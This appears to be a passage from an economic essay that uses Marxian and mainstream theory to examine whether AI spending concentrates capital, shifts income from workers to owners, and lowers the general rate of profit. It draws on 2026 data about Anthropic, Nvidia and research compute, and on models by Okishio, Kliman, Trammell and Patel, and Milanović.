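One comes from the American magazine *Monthly Review* and the book *Monopoly Capital* (1966), by the economists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy. They argued that the few giant firms dominating an industry avoid undercutting one another's prices. Costs keep falling, so the **surplus**, the difference between what society produces and what it costs to produce, keeps rising. The firms can't find enough profitable investments for the surplus, and the economy stagnates unless something else absorbs it.

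*The Fetishism of AI* puts AI in this tradition. It treats the data-centre boom as an outlet for a handful of monopolistic companies and compares it with the American railway boom. It also argues that credit made these companies' current level of investment possible, because reaching it out of actual profits would have taken many years. The claim about credit is weak for the four companies the paper names, since their cash from operations covered most of their capital spending until this year. It describes Anthropic and OpenAI much better.

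*Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Economics* (Goodell Ugalde, 2026) applies Baran and Sweezy in more detail and describes three outlets for surplus. The first is spending by the rich and by institutions, including organisations that adopt AI to look modern. The second is investment that firms make because they have capital to place, whether or not anyone needs the product. The third is the lopsided growth of one sector, which then depends on promises about the future. Goodell Ugalde expects the boom to end in falling asset prices, layoffs and pension losses, after which the surviving firms absorb the others' customers.

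The claim about looking modern is the easiest to test. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Organisations might buy a first subscription for prestige, but they are unlikely to raise their spending ninefold for that reason. This doesn't prove that AI makes them more productive, and the paper appeared in March, before most of the growth.

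Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, gives the other explanation, **overaccumulation**, in which owners have more capital than they can invest at a good rate of profit. On this view, investors moved into AI because returns elsewhere were poor, and the boom is a shift into finance that accompanies declining American power. As evidence, Timcke cites enormous spending alongside persistent operating losses, speculative valuations and fragile revenue.

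The losses have since become a less convincing argument. Anthropic made an operating profit in one quarter of 2026 and a loss equal to 3% of revenue in the next, partly because of its charity matching. The valuation is still speculative. At $1.5 trillion, the company was worth about 22 times its yearly revenue, and on its first day of trading the share price reached $114.99 and fell back to near $95 within hours.

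### Economies of scale in foundation models

Mainstream economists reach a similar conclusion about concentration without a theory of surplus value. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek study foundation models, which are large models that other businesses can adapt to many uses. They argue that the market for the most capable ones tends towards **natural monopoly**, where one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several. They expect intense competition among models behind the frontier.

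*Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) describes competition among leading developers as fierce, but warns that economies of scale and scope could increase concentration later. One risk is tipping, where a small lead grows until one firm has most of the market. Another is vertical integration, where a company that controls chips or cloud services favours its own models. The paper proposes competition policy as the remedy. Marx also thought that monopolies would lead the state to intervene, but he saw this as a sign that private ownership was reaching its limits.

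Their argument is close to Marx's point about larger capitals, and it gives a better reason for it. Average cost falls because the cost of training is fixed. It would fall in the same way if that cost were entirely researchers' salaries, so the explanation doesn't depend on the organic composition.

The four accounts differ most on what will happen to profits.

| Account | Why capital gathers | Leading firms' profits | Evidence against it |
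|---|---|---|---|
| Marx | Scale lowers costs, and credit and mergers combine capitals | Move towards the general rate while firms still compete | Smaller firms keep overtaking larger ones |
| Monopoly capital | Dominant firms need outlets for a growing surplus | Stay high while the wider economy stagnates | Price wars among the giants |
| Overaccumulation (Timcke) | Returns elsewhere are poor | Never justify the investment | Lasting operating profits from AI |
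| Korinek and Vipra | Training costs are fixed and extra users are cheap to serve | High for the best model, low for those behind it | Several developers stay level at the frontier |

The evidence doesn't yet settle which of the four accounts best describes AI. Anthropic's near break-even results fit Marx and Timcke better than Baran and Sweezy, though the results may only reflect heavy spending on the next model. Five developers each hold between 4% and 11% of the world's compute, which doesn't look like a natural monopoly. But Korinek and Vipra described a tendency toward one, and the top two developers' compute is growing faster than the rest of the world's.

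Marx and Goodell Ugalde would expect the companies that survived a slump to come out larger. Those companies might not be today's leading developers, since Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments and its biggest suppliers have profitable older businesses. If Anthropic couldn't pay, the companies best placed to take over its customers and models would include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, to which it owes at least $276 billion.

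## Does spending on compute shift income from workers to owners?

Spending on compute doesn't by itself shift income from workers to owners. In Marx's terms, a larger compute bill raises *k*, the ratio of constant to variable capital, while such a shift is a rise in *e*, the rate of surplus value. Ignoring depreciation, the **labour share** (the part of income that goes to workers as pay) is *v*/(*v* + *s*), or 1/(1 + *e*), and *k* doesn't appear in it.

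Spending on compute can shift income from workers to owners if companies that buy more compute employ fewer people. That could happen inside AI companies, if compute replaces researchers, or in the businesses that use AI. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) treats these cases separately, because an AI company could automate its own research while its customers keep hiring, or the reverse.

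### When cheaper machines raise capital's share

Economists measure how readily producers replace labour with capital by the **elasticity of substitution**, σ. If machines become half as expensive relative to workers, firms use twice as many machines per worker when σ is 1, four times as many when σ is 2, and only 1.4 times as many when σ is 0.5. Because each machine now costs half as much relative to a worker, spending on machines rises relative to wages only if firms more than double the number of machines per worker, which requires a σ above 1.

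The standard formula assumes that σ is constant:

*Y* = *A*[*αK*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *α*)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *Y* is output, *K* the quantity of capital, *L* the quantity of labour, *A* productivity, and *α* the weight on capital. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes *AK*^*α* *L*^(1−*α*).) A firm that minimises its costs, with a wage *w* and a rental price of capital *r*, chooses

*K*/*L* = [*α*/(1 − *α*)]^σ × (*w*/*r*)^σ

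Multiplying both sides by *r*/*w* gives capital's income divided by labour's:

*rK*/*wL* = [*α*/(1 − *α*)]^σ × (*w*/*r*)^(σ−1)

When capital gets cheaper, *w*/*r* rises. The exponent σ − 1 determines how much this raises or lowers capital's share of income. The table starts from an economy where capital receives 40% of income.

| σ | Machines per worker after their price halves | Capital's share after the price halves | Capital's share after the price falls to a tenth |
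|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | 32% | 17% |
| 1 | 2 times | 40% | 40% |
| 1.25 | 2.4 times | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 4 times | 57% | 87% |

Marx's *k* follows the same rule. It equals (*p*/*w*) × (*M*/*L*), so if the physical ratio *M*/*L* responds to prices with elasticity σ, *k* changes in proportion to (*w*/*p*)^(σ−1). In the spinning example, *k* rose from 1 to 7 while means of production became about fifty times cheaper relative to wages. If the price change alone had caused this rise, σ would be about 1.5. But inventions also changed how much cotton one spinner could handle, regardless of prices, so we can't infer σ from Marx's figures.

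### Compute and researchers

AI research uses compute both to test new ideas (experimental compute) and to run the AI agents that write the code and sometimes suggest the ideas (inference compute). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the two separately and considers how a shortage of either could hold research back. Experimental compute makes researchers more useful, as laboratory equipment does, while inference compute can do their work.

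Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of compute. Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, halving the price of compute relative to wages would lead a developer to use six times as much compute per employee and triple its ratio of compute spending to wages.

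Their other model gives the opposite answer. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models, so it replaces compute with the number of such experiments a developer can afford. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (a negative value is impossible in the model). If σ is zero, developers need experiments and researchers in fixed proportions, and neither can replace the other.

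The answers differ because compute became cheaper while frontier-scale experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute halves but the newest model takes ten times as much compute to train, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much.

The data are too weak to settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of OpenAI's ratio of research compute to training compute, 1:3 in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed. Using a fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so that model's very close fit is weak evidence for it. Their headcounts also include sales and office staff.

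Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research in the years they studied. Their estimates therefore treat compute as equipment and can't show how easily today's AI agents replace researchers.

A σ below 1 protects human researchers' pay only while AI agents are poor substitutes for them. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson works out how much faster AI research could go with a fixed amount of compute and unlimited research labour. If compute and labour have equal weights and σ is about 0.7, the limit is six times today's speed. Economists' estimates of σ range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the limit between 2 and 100 times today's speed. In all these cases, compute becomes the scarce input as AI researchers multiply, so nearly all the income from research would go to whoever owns the compute.

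### How much of the work is AI doing?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure AI's contribution. METR, which evaluates AI models, had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

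Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this leaves out compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, they produce more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

where labour includes work by AI. Suppose research now runs twice as fast as before and R&D compute has doubled. Compute alone would have made research 2^0.45 = 1.37 times as fast, and labour must account for the other 1.46. In logarithms, 45% of the acceleration came from compute. Tadepalli's own calculation puts AI's contribution below half.

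This model can't show whether compute replaces labour, because its form fixes σ at 1. It implies that a cost-minimising developer would spend 45% of its research budget on compute. Anthropic seems to spend more. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research. Research compute therefore cost at least $4.5 billion, while the entire staff cost $3.15 billion. Even if every employee were a researcher, compute would be at least 59% of research spending. Either the model's compute weight of 0.45 is too low, or much of the R&D compute goes into final training runs, which aren't experiments.

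AI agents used only a small part of Anthropic's research compute this summer, but the use of agents is growing quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of the company's research compute in one week of July. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has been doubling roughly every month. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the code each engineer contributed per day in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the earlier level, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

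### Hiring and pay at the developers

AI companies are still hiring fast. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that staff numbers grow 2-fold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at DeepMind. If compute is replacing workers at these companies, it is at most slowing the growth in their staff.

The kinds of jobs on offer have changed. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted open positions in March 2026.

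| Share of open positions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related roles, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Of which helping customers adopt AI | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The shift towards sales doesn't show that AI is taking over research jobs, because rapidly growing revenue would also explain it. Denain and Hutcheson give no earlier figure for research, so research's share may not have fallen. Job postings are also an imprecise measure of hiring, since one posting can lead to ten hires or none.

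Workers at AI developers haven't lost income to the owners. For every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $55 on compute and $30 on other non-staff costs, which left $15 for workers and owners. The workers received $19, so the owners took a $4 loss. About 70% of the workers' pay was in shares, which makes them owners too.

### Has cheaper capital lowered the labour share?

The best-known evidence of such a shift comes from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who found in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) that workers' share of corporate income had fallen in most countries and industries since the early 1980s. The share tended to fall more where the price of investment goods, such as computers, had fallen faster. They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, at about 1.25 and attributed roughly half of the decline to cheaper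 investment goods.

Most other estimates are lower. Robert Chirinko's survey *σ: The Long and Short of It* (2008) put the likely range at 0.4 to 0.6. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, in *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), used data on individual factories to estimate a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the United States.

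Trammell and Patel add two arguments from history. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40% for centuries, although the amount of capital has grown enormously. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input.

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 0.6, halving the price of capital would lower capital's share of income from 40% to about 34%. Cheaper computers should then have raised the labour share, so something else must explain why it fell.

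David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues offer an explanation in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). The most productive firms in an industry tend to have high profits and a low labour share. If new technology or global competition lets them win more customers, the industry's labour share falls even if every firm pays its workers the same share of its income as before. Suppose two firms each have half of an industry's income, and one pays 70% of its income to workers while the other pays 30%. The industry's labour share is 50%. If the second firm grows to 70% of the industry's income, the labour share falls to 42%. Autor and colleagues found that the labour share had fallen most in the American industries where sales had become most concentrated, and that most of the fall came from this kind of shift between firms.

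Nvidia is an extreme example. If its wages were the $16 billion assumed earlier for the first half of its financial year, workers received about 12% of its wages and operating profit combined. The share is low because Nvidia's technical lead brought in enormous profits that few people share in as employees, not because machines replaced its workers.

One such company can affect national figures. Suppose the rest of American business produces $23 trillion a year and pays 54% of it to workers. Nvidia's operating profit is running at about $260 billion a year. Adding that profit, plus $32 billion of wages, would lower the national labour share by about half a percentage point. (The true effect is probably smaller, because some of Nvidia's income arises abroad.)

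Bontadini and colleagues warn against using aggregate data to infer AI's effect on the whole economy, because a few frontier companies do most of the investing. An estimate of σ from these data may mainly reflect how those companies operate.

### What the labour statistics can attribute to AI

Most of the fall in the American labour share happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers in non-farm businesses received about 63% of output in 2000 and about 57% in 2016. The share was just under 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI may have contributed to the recent part of that decline, but the series can't separate its effect from other influences on profits and wages.

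Official accounts also hide some of AI's effects. Suppose a law firm has an income of $100 million and pays $60 million to its staff, then replaces $20 million of staff with machines. If it owns the machines, its labour share falls from 60% to 40%. If it pays $20 million for a cloud subscription instead, statisticians count the subscription as a purchase, like stationery. The firm's income becomes $80 million, of which staff receive $40 million, so its labour share falls only to 50%. The other $20 million appears as income of the software industry, so a researcher looking only at law firms would underestimate the shift.

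Bontadini and colleagues argue that a business has to reorganise its work before it can make good use of AI. Until it does, its accounts will understate how far cheap AI will eventually replace labour.

Employment records can isolate AI's effect better, because researchers can compare jobs AI can do with jobs it can't. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen did this with American payroll data in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to the least exposed occupations, after allowing for events that affected a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

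That comparison rules out a general slump, which would hit both exposed and unexposed jobs in the same firm. A cause specific to the exposed occupations, such as the end of a hiring boom in software, is harder to rule out, though the pattern held without technology companies in the sample. A fall in the total number of white-collar jobs would be weaker evidence, since high interest rates or earlier overhiring could cause it without AI.

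Fewer jobs for young workers need not change the labour share much, because young workers earn a small part of all wages. The effect would be larger if their competition for work lowered other people's pay, as Marx expected of the displaced workers he called a surplus population.

### The case that full automation would concentrate wealth

Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, argue that the historical evidence on σ will no longer be a reliable guide once machines can do all work. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to become more unequal because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because when machines need workers, each extra machine is worth less than the last and makes workers more valuable, so capital accumulation limits itself.

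Full automation would remove this limit. If robots can build and run other robots, more capital no longer runs short of people to use it. Capital's share of income would rise towards 100%, and the distribution of income would come to depend on who owns capital. (Marx's theory has a different end point, because without workers there would be no surplus value for the owners to receive.)

Ownership is much less equal than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put American incomes at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and holdings of public shares at over 0.9. About 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of the population holds about half of its wealth in housing, which would gain little from automation.

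Trammell and Patel expect the people who save most and earn the highest returns to keep pulling away from everyone else. The best investments may also be closed to small savers. Private companies hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Trammell and Patel gave xAI as an example of a company that an ordinary pension saver couldn't buy into. SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Anthropic have since sold shares to the public, but public investors could buy Anthropic only at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, after its earlier owners had made most of the gains so far.

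Their remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners can't escape it by moving their investments. They also favour heavier taxes on large inheritances.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts the whole scenario. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to imagine AI that can do everything while property laws still work as they do now. He also points out that when farming stopped needing most workers, people created other work that others valued. The farming example doesn't quite answer Trammell and Patel, because former farm workers moved into jobs that machines couldn't do, and full automation would leave no such jobs. It does apply if customers still prefer humans for some services.

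### Does a high σ mean that labour's share goes to zero?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may push σ above 1 and raise capital's share, but disputes that the share would therefore reach 100%. That would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital to grow without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if its return always exceeds the machines' yearly loss in value plus the roughly 3–5% that savers want for postponing spending, however many machines there are. Rapid progress makes this condition harder to meet, because new AI makes last year's equipment obsolete.

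With σ = 2, *α* = 0.4 and *A* = 1 in the production function above, the yearly return on capital falls towards *α*^(σ/(σ−1)), or 16%, as capital grows without limit. If savers want a 4% return after depreciation, capital grows forever only if machines lose less than 12% of their value a year. Otherwise it stops growing, and the economy's output divides as follows.

| Machines' yearly loss of value | Replacing machines | Profit for owners | Pay for workers |
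|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No stable division: workers' share falls towards zero | | |
| 16% | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| 20% | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 26% | 46% | 7% | 47% |

In the 20% row, capital's share is 67% as economists usually measure it, but most of that money only replaces old machines. Workers receive three quarters of the income that people can spend or save. AI chips lose value quickly, so a high capital share in an AI-heavy economy may greatly overstate what owners gain.

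Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers as long as their labour matters. Suppose the government takes half of the owners' profit in the 20% row. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax, they need 8% before it, and they let the stock of machines shrink until it pays that much. The labour share rises from 33% to 43%, but wages fall by 22% because each worker now has less than half as many machines. Even if the government gave all the tax revenue to workers, they would be about 7% worse off than without the tax.

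The result depends on savers refusing to accept a return below 4%. If they kept saving at a lower return, the tax would cost workers less and could leave them better off. Trammell and Patel concede that their tax would slow growth more than a capital tax does today. They defend it for an economy where wages have almost disappeared, so there is little pay left for it to reduce.

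## Will the general rate of profit fall as AI spreads?

Marx's theory doesn't settle whether the general rate of profit will fall as AI spreads. By the formula *r* = *e*/(1 + *k*), the rate falls only if *k*, the ratio of constant to variable capital, grows fast enough to outweigh any rise in *e*, the rate of surplus value. Companies that replace staff with AI raise both. The outcome depends mostly on whether wages keep pace with productivity and on how cheap the equipment becomes. The world's rate of profit has probably fallen slowly since 1960, though economists disagree about how to measure it.

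### Marx's law

Chapter 13 of Volume III of *Capital* starts with 100 workers who together earn £100 a week and produce £100 of surplus value. Marx then supposes that the value of their machinery and materials grows.

| *c* | *v* | *s* | *r* | *r* if the workers were unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 66⅔% | 400% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 200% |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 33⅓% | 100% |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 25% | 66⅔% |
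| 400 | 100 | 100 | 20% | 50% |

(The last column isn't Marx's. It shows the rate if employers paid no wages and kept the whole £200 of value that the workers add.)

Marx reasoned that capitalists compete by raising productivity, which generally means giving each worker more equipment and materials. These get cheaper as productivity rises, but he thought their total value would still grow relative to wages. In his account, once the main industries have mechanised, the average composition of capital rises and the general rate of profit falls. He called this a tendency because other factors, such as cheaper machinery, can slow or reverse it.

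Total profit can grow while the rate falls. In another of Marx's examples, variable capital rises from 2 million to 3 million and constant capital from 4 million to 15 million. With *e* still at 100%, the rate of profit halves from 33⅓% to 16⅔%, but total profit rises from 2 million to 3 million. Marx thought total profit had to rise in the long run, because the same accumulation that lowers the rate also employs more workers. Record profits during an AI boom therefore don't refute the law. Neither does Nvidia's 177% return, because the law is about the average rate of profit across all capital.

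### Can the rate of surplus value keep up?

Marx's table holds *e* at 100%, and the conclusion depends on that. Hirsch sets out the argument as four assumptions: *k* rises without limit, *e* never exceeds some ceiling *b*, employers still pay some wages, and capitalism can't survive below some minimum rate of profit. Then

*r* = *s*/(*c* + *v*) ≤ *bv*/(*c* + *v*) < *b*/*k*

If *e* could never exceed 300%, for example, the rate of profit would be below 3% once *k* passed 100. Hirsch accepts the logic but sees no reason for a ceiling on *e*, because a worker with a lot of machinery can produce far more without needing a higher wage to live on.

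However, the rate of profit has a ceiling that doesn't depend on *e*. If all new value comes from labour, profit can't exceed the value that workers add. In the last row of the table, that caps the rate at 50% even if the workers live on nothing, which is lower than the 66⅔% in the first row. Marx makes this point in chapter 15, noting that two workers who each work 12 hours can't produce as much surplus value as 24 workers who each provide two hours of it.

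This ceiling keeps falling only if the value of equipment per worker keeps rising. Each worker will probably have more chips as AI spreads, but if chips get cheaper fast enough, the value of equipment per worker may not rise.

In *Crisis Theory, the Law of the Tendency of the Profit Rate*, Michael Heinrich (2013) argues that Marx never proved the law and that nobody can. Even if *k* is certain to rise, the theory doesn't show that it must rise faster than *e*. The productivity gains that give workers more machines also make the goods they buy cheaper, so less of the working day goes to covering wages and *e* rises too.

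Marx wrote the manuscript behind the published chapters in 1864–65. Heinrich (2016), in *“Capital” after MEGA*, argues from the complete edition of Marx's and Engels's works that in the 1870s Marx questioned the manuscript's results about the falling rate. That would make the law less central to Marx's mature thought, though it has no bearing on whether the law is true.

Kliman, Freeman and colleagues reply in *The Unmaking of Marx's Capital* that Heinrich misreads the law as a prediction of what must happen, when Marx meant it to explain what does happen. This reading may answer Heinrich's objection, but investors and governments could then use the law only to explain a fall in profitability after the event, not to forecast whether AI will cause one.

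In *The Capitalist in the 21st Century*, Villarreal (2026) tries to defend the prediction that the rate of profit will fall. He argues that competition always pushes firms to invest more of their profits, which adds to constant capital, while nothing pushes the rate of surplus value (*e*) steadily in one direction. If owners keep reinvesting 60% of gross profit until investment only replaces worn-out equipment, net profit settles at two thirds of depreciation. At 80%, it settles at a quarter. British records going back to 1830 show a stronger long-run trend in investment than in labour's share of income, which rose steeply until the Second World War and then declined.

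Villarreal allows one exception, which is that AI capable of doing any job might persistently raise the rate of exploitation. His defence of the law is therefore weakest for the technology that has revived interest in it.

### Okishio's theorem

In *Technical changes and the rate of profit* (1961), Nobuo Okishio assumed that firms adopt a new technique only if it cuts their costs at current prices, and that real wages (the goods that an hour's pay buys) stay the same. He proved that under these conditions, once competition has evened out returns again, the general rate of profit can't be lower than before.

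The machines-and-bread economy from the explanation of prices of production can illustrate this. Both industries earn a 25% rate of profit, a machine costs 1.25 loaves, and bakers make 100 loaves with 40 machines and 30 loaves of wages. One bakery then finds a way to make 100 loaves with 50 machines and 10 loaves of wages, and the others later copy it.

| | Before | One bakery mechanises | All bakeries have mechanised |
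|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a machine, in loaves | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| Innovator's cost of 100 loaves | 80 | 72.5 | 78.8 |
| Innovator's rate of profit | 25% | 37.9% | 26.9% |
| Machine makers' rate of profit | 25% | 25% | 26.9% |

The innovator loses most of its extra profit when its competitors catch up, as Marx expected. But the general rate of profit ends at 26.9%, higher than it started, even though baking now uses far more machinery per worker.

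The explanation is the rise in *e*, the rate of surplus value. An hour's work still earns the same amount of bread, but 100 loaves now take 70 units of labour instead of 100, counting the labour in the machines, so *e* rises from 100% to 186%. Measured in labour values, *k* rises from 1⅓ to about 7 in baking. In machine making it rises from 4 to 5.7, because the workers' bread now takes less labour to make. Across the two industries, the rise in *e* more than offsets the rise in *k*.

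Bowles (1981), in *Technical change and the profit rate*, gives a short proof that the result is general. The bakeries illustrate the argument. If they wasted six machines for every 100 loaves they made by the new method, their cost would be 56 × 1.25 + 10 = 80, the same as before, so no price would have to change and everyone would still earn 25%. If the waste then stopped, baking would need fewer machines and no more of anything else. The economy would have a larger surplus from the same inputs, so the rate that every industry can earn would have to rise.

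The proof assumes that there are no scarce natural resources, that each industry makes one product, that all labour is alike, and that firms use up all their equipment within one period. The theorem shows that, under these conditions, new techniques can't by themselves cause the rate of profit to fall. Bowles stresses that this doesn't disprove a falling rate of profit. New techniques also have no effect on the general rate if they only cheapen a good that neither workers nor other industries need, directly or indirectly. An AI system that only made entertainment for rich owners wouldn't change the general rate, while one that cut the cost of food or software could raise it.

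Links' *The declining rate of profit* argues that Okishio assumes his conclusion by taking for granted that rising productivity always lowers the price of equipment by more than its quantity grows. The example shows that this is wrong, because the rate of profit rises even though bakers use more machines and nobody has found a better way to make them. The theorem needs only the weaker assumption that firms don't adopt methods that raise their costs.

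Some statistical evidence supports it too. Li, Gu and Liang studied American non-financial corporations from 1947 to 2018 and found that the rising organic composition of capital had raised the average rate of profit in the long run, once they controlled for real wages.

### What happens if real wages rise?

Real wages have risen a great deal since Marx's time, so Okishio's assumption that they stay fixed isn't realistic over the long run. If workers in the example win a raise after the bakeries mechanise, the general rate of profit can fall instead of rising.

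| Rise in real wages | *e* | General rate of profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 186% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 160% | 25.1% |
| 43% | 100% | 19.3% |

A raise of 43% restores the old rate of surplus value, so workers again receive half of the value they add. Mechanisation then lowers the general rate of profit from 25% to 19.3%, much as in Marx's table. The break-even raise is just over 10%.

Marx and Okishio therefore disagree less than people often suppose. New equipment can lower the rate of profit if wages roughly keep up with productivity, but it raises the rate if wages stand still. Okishio concluded that the rate of profit depends on the struggle between workers and owners over wages. For AI, this reverses a common reading of Marx. The general rate of profit should rise if AI weakens workers' bargaining power and holds down their pay, and is more likely to fall if workers share in the gains.

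### Falling prices and historical costs

Okishio's theorem compares two settled states of the economy, one before the change and one after. Decades later, Okishio (2001), in *Competition and Production Prices*, wrote that the result has no realistic meaning unless competition establishes a new equilibrium.

Kliman (2005), in *The Okishio Theorem*, argues that it often won't, because new techniques keep arriving before prices have settled. In his example, one industry makes iron and the other wheat. Each period, both raise output and iron use by 10% but labour by only 1.2%. Real wages don't change. Okishio's rate of profit, which values inputs and outputs at the same prices, rises from 22% to 25%.

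But prices keep falling in Kliman's example, because each unit contains less labour than the last. Firms end up selling goods at about 92% of the price those goods had when the firms bought their inputs. The return on the money they actually spent is therefore 1.25 × 0.92 − 1, or 15%, down steadily from 22%. *A general refutation of Okishio's theorem* (Freeman, 1998) generalises the argument. Kliman accepts that if innovation stopped, prices would settle and the rate would move back towards Okishio's figure.

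Kliman's figures are correct, but they measure prices in labour time, or in a currency that always represents the same amount of labour, which ordinary money does not. If inflation kept the prices of iron and wheat constant, the same firms would report a profit of 25%. Even when their return is 15% in Kliman's terms, they can buy 25% more iron and wheat at the end of the period than at the start.

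Kliman's measure matters most to firms with debts. A company that borrows money to buy chips still owes the original price, even if new chips with the same computing power cost far less by the time it has to repay.

### Equipment that lasts for years

Okishio assumed that firms use up everything they buy within one period, while AI chips last for several years. Earlier economists had extended the theorem to such fixed capital and found that it still held. Lyu (2025) argues in *Fixed Capital, the Cost Criterion, and the Falling Rate of Profit* that they did so by changing the meaning of cost without saying so. They counted the normal profit on a machine as part of the cost of using it, which Okishio had not done.

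Suppose a company can save $10 million a year in wages by buying $30 million of chips that last five years. Depreciation is $6 million a year, so its operating costs fall by $4 million a year, a 13.3% return on the $30 million. If the general rate of profit is 20%, a company that looks only at operating costs will buy the chips, but one that compares the return with what it could earn elsewhere won't.

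Lyu assumes that firms look only at operating costs. His model has three industries and an initial rate of profit of 38.7%, and equipment loses 8% of its value each year. One industry finds a method that uses 35% less labour but more equipment.

| Equipment compared with the old method | Operating cost | New general rate of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | Lower | 48.9% |
| 4.47 times | Lower | 38.7% |
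| 8 times | Lower | 30.0% |
| 14 times | Lower | 21.4% |
| 15.61 times | The same | 19.7% |

Firms in the model adopt the new method as long as it needs less than 15.61 times as much equipment as the old one, but the general rate of profit falls once the new method needs more than 4.47 times as much. The gap between the two thresholds grows as equipment lasts longer. It disappears if equipment lasts only one period, which restores Okishio's result, or if firms count a normal return on capital as a cost.

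I doubt the assumption about behaviour holds as a general rule, because large companies usually compare an investment with what else they could earn on the money. Marx didn't accept it either, writing in chapter 15 that no capitalist willingly introduces a method that lowers his own rate of profit.

The general rate of profit could still fall in some cases. If the company in the example can borrow $30 million at 6%, it pays $1.8 million a year in interest and keeps $2.2 million for its owners, even though the investment as a whole earns less than the general rate. A company may also accept a low return because it expects to lose its customers if it doesn't invest. Both motives seem common in the AI industry, where lenders have financed whole data centres at rates between 5% and 9%. If they are common enough, AI could lower the general rate of profit even if real wages stay constant.

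### Full automation

In Marx's theory, profit would disappear if AI took over all work, because nobody would produce surplus value. Branko Milanović's *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism* (2026) starts from this result but argues that profit need not disappear.

The economist Milanović divides the economy into an almost wholly automated sector and a sector that provides things people do better than machines, or that customers prefer to get from a person, such as nursing, sport, cooking and very good teaching. Competition evens out the rate of profit between the two, so the automated sector receives much of the surplus value that workers in the other sector produce.

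Suppose the automated sector has a capital of 900*c* and no workers, and the human sector has a capital of 20*c* + 80*v* and a rate of surplus value of 100%.

| Automated sector | Human sector | Surplus value | General rate | Profit of automated sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900*c* | 20*c* + 80*v* | 80 | 8% | 72 |
| 900*c* | 40*c* + 160*v* | 160 | 14.5% | 131 |
| 1,800*c* | 40*c* + 160*v* | 160 | 8% | 144 |
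| 900*c* | None | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The owners of the machines do well as long as the human sector exists. Milanović writes that the profit rate may even rise as labour-intensive work grows. The third row shows that the rate rises only if the human sector grows faster than the automated one. If both double, the rate stays at 8%.

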